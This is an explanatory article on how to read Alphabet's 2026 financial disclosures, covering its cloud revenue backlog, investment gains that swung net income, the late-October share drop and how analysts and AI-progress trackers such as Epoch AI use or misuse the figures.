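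When Google omits a figure one quarter, that is only weak evidence of bad news. Pichai gave no total for Gemini app users in April 2026, but by July the total was about 200 million higher than in February. Still, Google chooses which figures to include each quarter, so the published ones are likely to look better on average than the full set.

### Revenue backlog

Alphabet has less freedom in how it reports its revenue backlog, because accounting rules set out what it must disclose about unfulfilled contracts. The backlog was $519.5 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $513.9 billion was Google Cloud's. Rijo gives the total for September 2026 as $567.7 billion. Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in September 2025.

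Cloud's backlog made its largest jump in the first quarter of 2026, from $240 billion to over $460 billion. In the same quarter, Alphabet changed its definition of backlog to include contracts with an original term of one year or less. The investor glossary, dated September 2025, still has the older definition, which excludes them.

The new definition probably explains only a small part of the jump. Cloud's revenue was about $20 billion in that quarter, or $80 billion a year. Even if all of that came from short contracts, they would account for little more than a third of the $220 billion increase. The true share must be much lower, since many customers have longer contracts or pay for what they use without committing in advance. Growth rates calculated across the change in definition are still somewhat too high.

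In June, Alphabet expected to turn just over half of the backlog into revenue within 24 months. That averages about $130 billion a year, compared with about $123 billion for Cloud's third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion at an annual rate. So the backlog would roughly maintain Cloud's current revenue for two years, and further growth would have to come from new contracts or from customers who use more than they committed to. Pichai said in July that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

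The backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, which makes it firmer than a sales forecast. The timing of the revenue is uncertain because Alphabet can usually record cloud revenue only as customers use the services, and it has to build enough capacity first. Alphabet records most revenue from TPU systems when it hands over the hardware, so a large delivery can raise revenue in a single quarter. Alphabet will also receive the full value of a binding contract only if the customer can pay.

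### Customers that Google partly owns

Some of these customers are companies Google has invested in, such as Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Crux AI's contract, which Rijo found in the September 10-Q, is worth $16.8 billion, or 3% of the backlog. If Google signed it in the third quarter, the contract accounted for about a third of that quarter's $48.2 billion increase in backlog.

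Alphabet's accounts exclude sales between companies that it consolidates. Owning a minority stake in a business is not enough for Alphabet to consolidate it, so a contract with that business can enter the backlog much like any other customer's.

Anthropic is the more important case because it competes with Google in AI models, buys computing from it and has it as a shareholder. Alphabet's June note on the backlog names no customers, so it does not show how much of the backlog depends on Anthropic. In its notes on investments, Alphabet valued its main group of private stakes at $124.3 billion and wrote that these consisted primarily of "our investment in a private company", which it did not name. It had also agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further capital to a private company if that company met operational and financial targets by 2030. Both descriptions fit Anthropic, though Alphabet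 does not confirm it.

Critics of such arrangements worry that money may go round in a circle, with an investor funding a customer that spends the money on the investor's products. Alphabet does not record its investment as revenue, and it can record a sale only after supplying the computing. Anthropic also has paying customers and other investors, so it may not be relying on Google's money to pay Google. The circularity matters more if demand for Anthropic's models falls, which could reduce the value of Google's stake and weaken one of its largest customers at the same time.

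### How investment gains moved net income

Changes in the value of such stakes explain why Alphabet's net income fell so sharply in the third quarter of 2026.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $40.8 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Gain or loss on equity securities, before tax | $99.0 billion gain | $8.7 billion loss |
| Net income | $112.2 billion | $26.5 billion |

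凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) attributes the second-quarter gain to stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, and the third-quarter loss to similar stakes. According to Alphabet's June filing, $77.4 billion of the gain came from private companies and most of the rest from listed shares. SpaceX was still private at the start of the year and may have contributed to both parts, so these figures don't separate its gain from Anthropic's.

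Alphabet adjusts the value of its stakes in listed companies to the market price every quarter. It revalues most private stakes only when there is a transaction in the company's shares, such as a new funding round, or a lasting loss of value. In Alphabet's example, if a company raises money at a valuation 20% above its previous round, Alphabet may increase the value of its stake by 20%. A private company's funding round can therefore add billions to Alphabet's profit even if Alphabet sells nothing.

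According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026), Alphabet said the third-quarter loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, about 77% of the pre-tax loss. If the same proportion applied to the second-quarter gain, that gain added about $77 billion to net income. Without these changes in value, net income would have fallen by less than a tenth, from roughly $36 billion in the second quarter to roughly $33 billion in the third.

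The same effect distorted the comparison with a year earlier. Net income fell by 24% although operating income rose by 30%, because Alphabet had a $10.7 billion gain on equity securities in the third quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua.

Almost none of the second-quarter gain was cash. Alphabet's net gain on the securities it sold that quarter was $278 million. In its cash flow statement for the first half, Alphabet subtracted $135.8 billion of investment gains from net income to calculate cash from operations.

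## How analysts, journalists and AI-progress trackers use the figures

These investment gains also distort comparisons with analysts' forecasts. For the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported earnings of $9.11 a share, far above the average forecast. Without the gains, earnings would have been about $2.90 a share. FN2's *Alphabet Inc. earnings overview*, a page on an earnings-data site, still said the company had "crushed earnings estimates".

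Revenue was a fairer test, and Kataria found that it beat the consensus by 2.2%. The shares still fell more than 3% in after-hours trading because investors worried about how long the higher capex would take to pay off, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026).

### What analysts asked

Analysts raised the same worry on the July call. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary and transcript, lists questions about how Google divides its TPUs between itself and its customers, how it will keep its models at the frontier, and how renting computing capacity from companies such as SpaceX affects the Cloud business.

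Executives gave no figure for returns. They said that AI was still at an early stage and that they were increasingly optimistic about return on invested capital, the profit a company earns on the money it puts into its business. They were more specific about computing power, which they said goes first to developing artificial general intelligence and then to Search, YouTube and Cloud. Alphabet's accounts don't give this order of priority, so the call added information. But without percentages, outsiders can't work out how much of the new capacity goes to developing models.

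Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, joined the October call. Search revenue growth had slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report with a machine-assisted translation of the call, executives blamed exchange rates and changes in ad spending in some industries. They also acknowledged that queries in AI Mode were growing quickly and currently earned less. This helps explain why growth in paid clicks slowed even as search queries grew at their fastest rate in five years.

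Kurian also said all the TPU-related inventory was for contracts that customers had already signed. That makes Google less likely to be left with systems nobody ordered, though a customer could still fail to pay. Management expected returns well above its cost of capital over the whole investment cycle. Outsiders cannot test that forecast without knowing when the cycle ends.

### The share price fall of 29 October

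Alphabet's shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October, shortly before the results, and fell 10.5% to $290.91 in after-hours trading, 凤凰网 reported. Many early reports used this after-hours move when they said "about 10%". The fall in the next day's regular session was larger. *A potentially historic drop for Alphabet's stock drags US market lower* (The Korea Times, 2026) put it at 12.8% while the market was still open, and *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 하락...알파벳 시총 670조원 증발* (정, 2026) put it at 12.6% at the close.

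Alphabet's stock had its worst day in over 20 years, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), and Google has been listed only since 2004. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, put the loss of market value at nearly $500 billion, which is consistent with a 12.6% fall in a company with roughly 12.2 billion shares. 정 cited the Wall Street Journal as calling it the largest one-day drop ever, but that can be true only for Alphabet, because Nvidia lost almost $600 billion on 27 January 2025.

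The timing only partly supports the several headlines that attributed the fall to fears about AI spending. In July, Alphabet raised its capex forecast for the year by $15 billion and the shares fell about 3%. In October, it left the forecast unchanged and they fell four times as far. The new information in October was that revenue and adjusted earnings were both below forecasts, which Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss* described as unusual, and that Search was growing more slowly. Investors may have worried less about the cost of the data centres than about slower growth in Search, which has to help pay for them.

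About 400 companies in the S&P 500 rose that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reports that Microsoft edged lower although its Azure cloud business had grown 48%, while the software company ServiceNow fell about 27%. These price changes don't settle the question. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it can drop while use of the company's AI rises. Alphabet's fell just after Google's API token rate had grown 40% in a quarter.

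### Press totals and public bodies

Journalists often add up several companies' spending commitments. In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it combines server orders due next spring with rent due in the 2050s.

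At the end of September, Alphabet's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet begun equaled about a third of Bloomberg's $3 trillion total. Adding that total to capex forecasts would count many servers twice, as it would with Alphabet's own figures.

Totals across companies can also double-count. In August 2025, Meta reportedly agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud computing. A total that includes both Meta's commitment and Google's orders for the necessary servers counts two payments for the same machines. The dates differ too, because Oracle's financial quarters end a month earlier than Alphabet's. A month can matter because these figures can change quickly. Alphabet's commitments more than doubled in a single quarter.

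Public bodies are interested in the same contracts because of how companies finance them. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in the year. The Bank could have taken that total from company filings or from bond-market databases, which record each sale as it happens. Alphabet's filings show that it issued about $80 billion of notes in the first nine months of 2026, roughly a quarter of the Bank's figure for the full year.

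The filings also contain examples of what worries the Bank, including Alphabet's backstops for data centres and its promise to fund an unnamed private company.

### Epoch AI, the Stanford AI Index and forecasters

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, charts the combined capex of Alphabet and other large cloud companies as a measure of how fast they are building. The chart needs little processing, since each company reports its capex every quarter. The main caveat is that capex also pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

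Alphabet publishes no total for its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates one largely from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. It estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from TPUs, divides that by an estimated price per chip, and converts the result into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips. Each input is a range, and Epoch AI runs many simulations across the ranges to get a confidence interval.

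Uncertainty grows quickly in estimates of TPU numbers. Suppose Broadcom earned $20 billion from AI chips, with 60% to 80% of it from TPUs priced at $8,000 to $14,000 each. The number of TPUs could then be anywhere from about 860,000 to 2 million. A more exact figure for Alphabet's capex would not narrow that range, because capex also includes buildings, network equipment and chips from other suppliers.

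Epoch AI relies mainly on technical papers and its own estimates for the computing used to train particular models, and Alphabet's earnings documents add little to these. Epoch AI grades each estimate by how far off it might be, from a factor of about 3 for confident estimates to about 30 for speculative ones.

The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, takes much of its data on models and training from Epoch AI. Its main investment series comes from the data company Quid and covers acquisitions, minority stakes, private investments and public offerings. In the 2025 edition, the total for 2024 was $252.3 billion. Alphabet's capex of $52.5 billion that year isn't included, because buying a server isn't an investment in a company. Quoting the Index total as the world's spending on AI therefore leaves out most spending on data centres.

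Analysts can also use capex to check old predictions. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cited rising capex at Google and its rivals and forecast that annual AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026. Alphabet's capex forecast of $195–205 billion is about 40% of that, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also spending heavily. The prediction now looks low, although it covered only AI investment and Alphabet doesn't report AI capex separately from the rest.

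Executives also use the calls to claim that AI is speeding up their own engineers. In July, Pichai said that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months. In October, he said that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams had delivered 35% more code with 30% fewer errors in a few weeks of using Gemini 4 Argon, a new model. NetEase reported that he also expected "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, to speed up Google's releases over the next 12 months. These statements are useful as a dated record of what Google believes, but they are weak as measurements, because the July claim is a projection for one team and more code does not necessarily mean more useful software.

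Alphabet also cites trackers on its earnings calls. In October, Pichai cited the independent tracker Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index ranked Google's new Carbon model first with 59 points. A tracker that treated the ranking cited on the call as further evidence would be counting Artificial Analysis's result twice.

### Three claims followed back to Alphabet

After the July results, press reports said Alphabet's purchase commitments had risen by nearly $500 billion in one quarter. This is correct, since Alphabet reported $332.4 billion at the end of March and $811.0 billion at the end of June, an increase of $478.6 billion. The headline figure leaves out the timing, which was mostly long-term. The short-term part rose by only $62.7 billion, from $138.0 billion to $200.7 billion, and the other $415.9 billion was for later years. Growth then slowed, and commitments rose by $113.4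 billion in the following quarter.

Some secondary sources have reported Alphabet's API token rate imprecisely or incorrectly. In its April transcript, Alphabet defined the rate of 16 billion tokens a minute as direct API use by customers. A call summary by MarketBeat (2026) kept the number but shortened the description to "via APIs", which could include Google's own products. Three months later, Pichai compared the new rate of 22 billion with the old one. AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* contains two versions of his remarks, and one gives the old rate as "$16 billion", which a reader or a program that collects financial data could mistake for revenue.

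An error that doesn't involve a dollar figure is harder to spot. In the same July remarks, Pichai said that Google had cut the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch. One of AllMind's versions has "AI model responses", which turns a claim about one search feature into a claim about Google's models in general. Someone estimating the cost of running Gemini could easily use it. The surrounding sentences are about Search, so "AI Mode" is almost certainly right.

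### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat all capex as spending on AI, or even on training models. The 2024 edition of the Stanford AI Index estimated that the computing used to train Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, cost $191 million. Alphabet's capex in 2023 was $32.3 billion, about 170 times as much. The estimate covers only training the final model, not failed experiments or researchers' pay. Training may also take a larger share today. But most of a year's capex buys equipment that Google will use for several years and for many purposes.

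Comparisons of token counts between companies can mislead because companies define the counts differently. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion in a 30-day month. Google's monthly count across all its products, 1.3 quadrillion, was five times that, but its own API processed 7 billion tokens a minute at the time, only 17% more than OpenAI's. Even the API comparison is rough, because the two companies' models divide text into tokens differently and the counts cover different sets of customers and free uses.

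Matching companies' quarters by name can cause errors of up to a year. Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 ran from July to September 2026. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so its third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in October 2025. An analyst who matched the two to estimate how much of Alphabet's capex went to Nvidia would be comparing purchases and sales about a year apart. The closest match is Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2027, though it ends almost a month after Alphabet's.

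FN2 confusingly labels Alphabet's July–September results "Calendar Q4 2026", apparently after the quarter in which Alphabet published them. It also gives the market's reaction as a 1.6% rise, although the shares fell more than 12%.

Summaries and translations are useful for finding a passage but risky to cite. MarketBeat warns that its summary is AI-generated and may contain errors. 网易's headline for the October call says 2027 will be a "golden year of productivity", but quoting that phrase in English as management's words means translating a machine-assisted translation. The article also cautions that management did not promise a big improvement in free cash flow next year. Alphabet's own transcript, checked against the recording where the wording matters, avoids most of these problems.

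### The case for using the figures

The alternatives to Alphabet's own figures are mostly worse. Leaked numbers and analysts' estimates appear irregularly, often without a clear date or method. Alphabet reports its capex for each quarter, so outsiders can compare each figure with the company's earlier forecast and with the same quarter a year before. The annual audit and the executives' certifications add further protection against misstatement.

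Other companies' reports make false figures harder to sustain. Broadcom publishes its revenue from AI chips, lenders know how much Alphabet has borrowed, and large customers such as Anthropic have to describe their own contracts when they sell shares to the public. A company could not overstate its orders for long without contradicting one of these sources. Token and user counts are much harder to check this way because only Google can see the logs behind them.

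The October results are evidence that Alphabet publishes figures it would rather not disclose. They showed slower growth in Search and a second quarter of negative free cash flow, and shareholders lost nearly $500 billion the next day.
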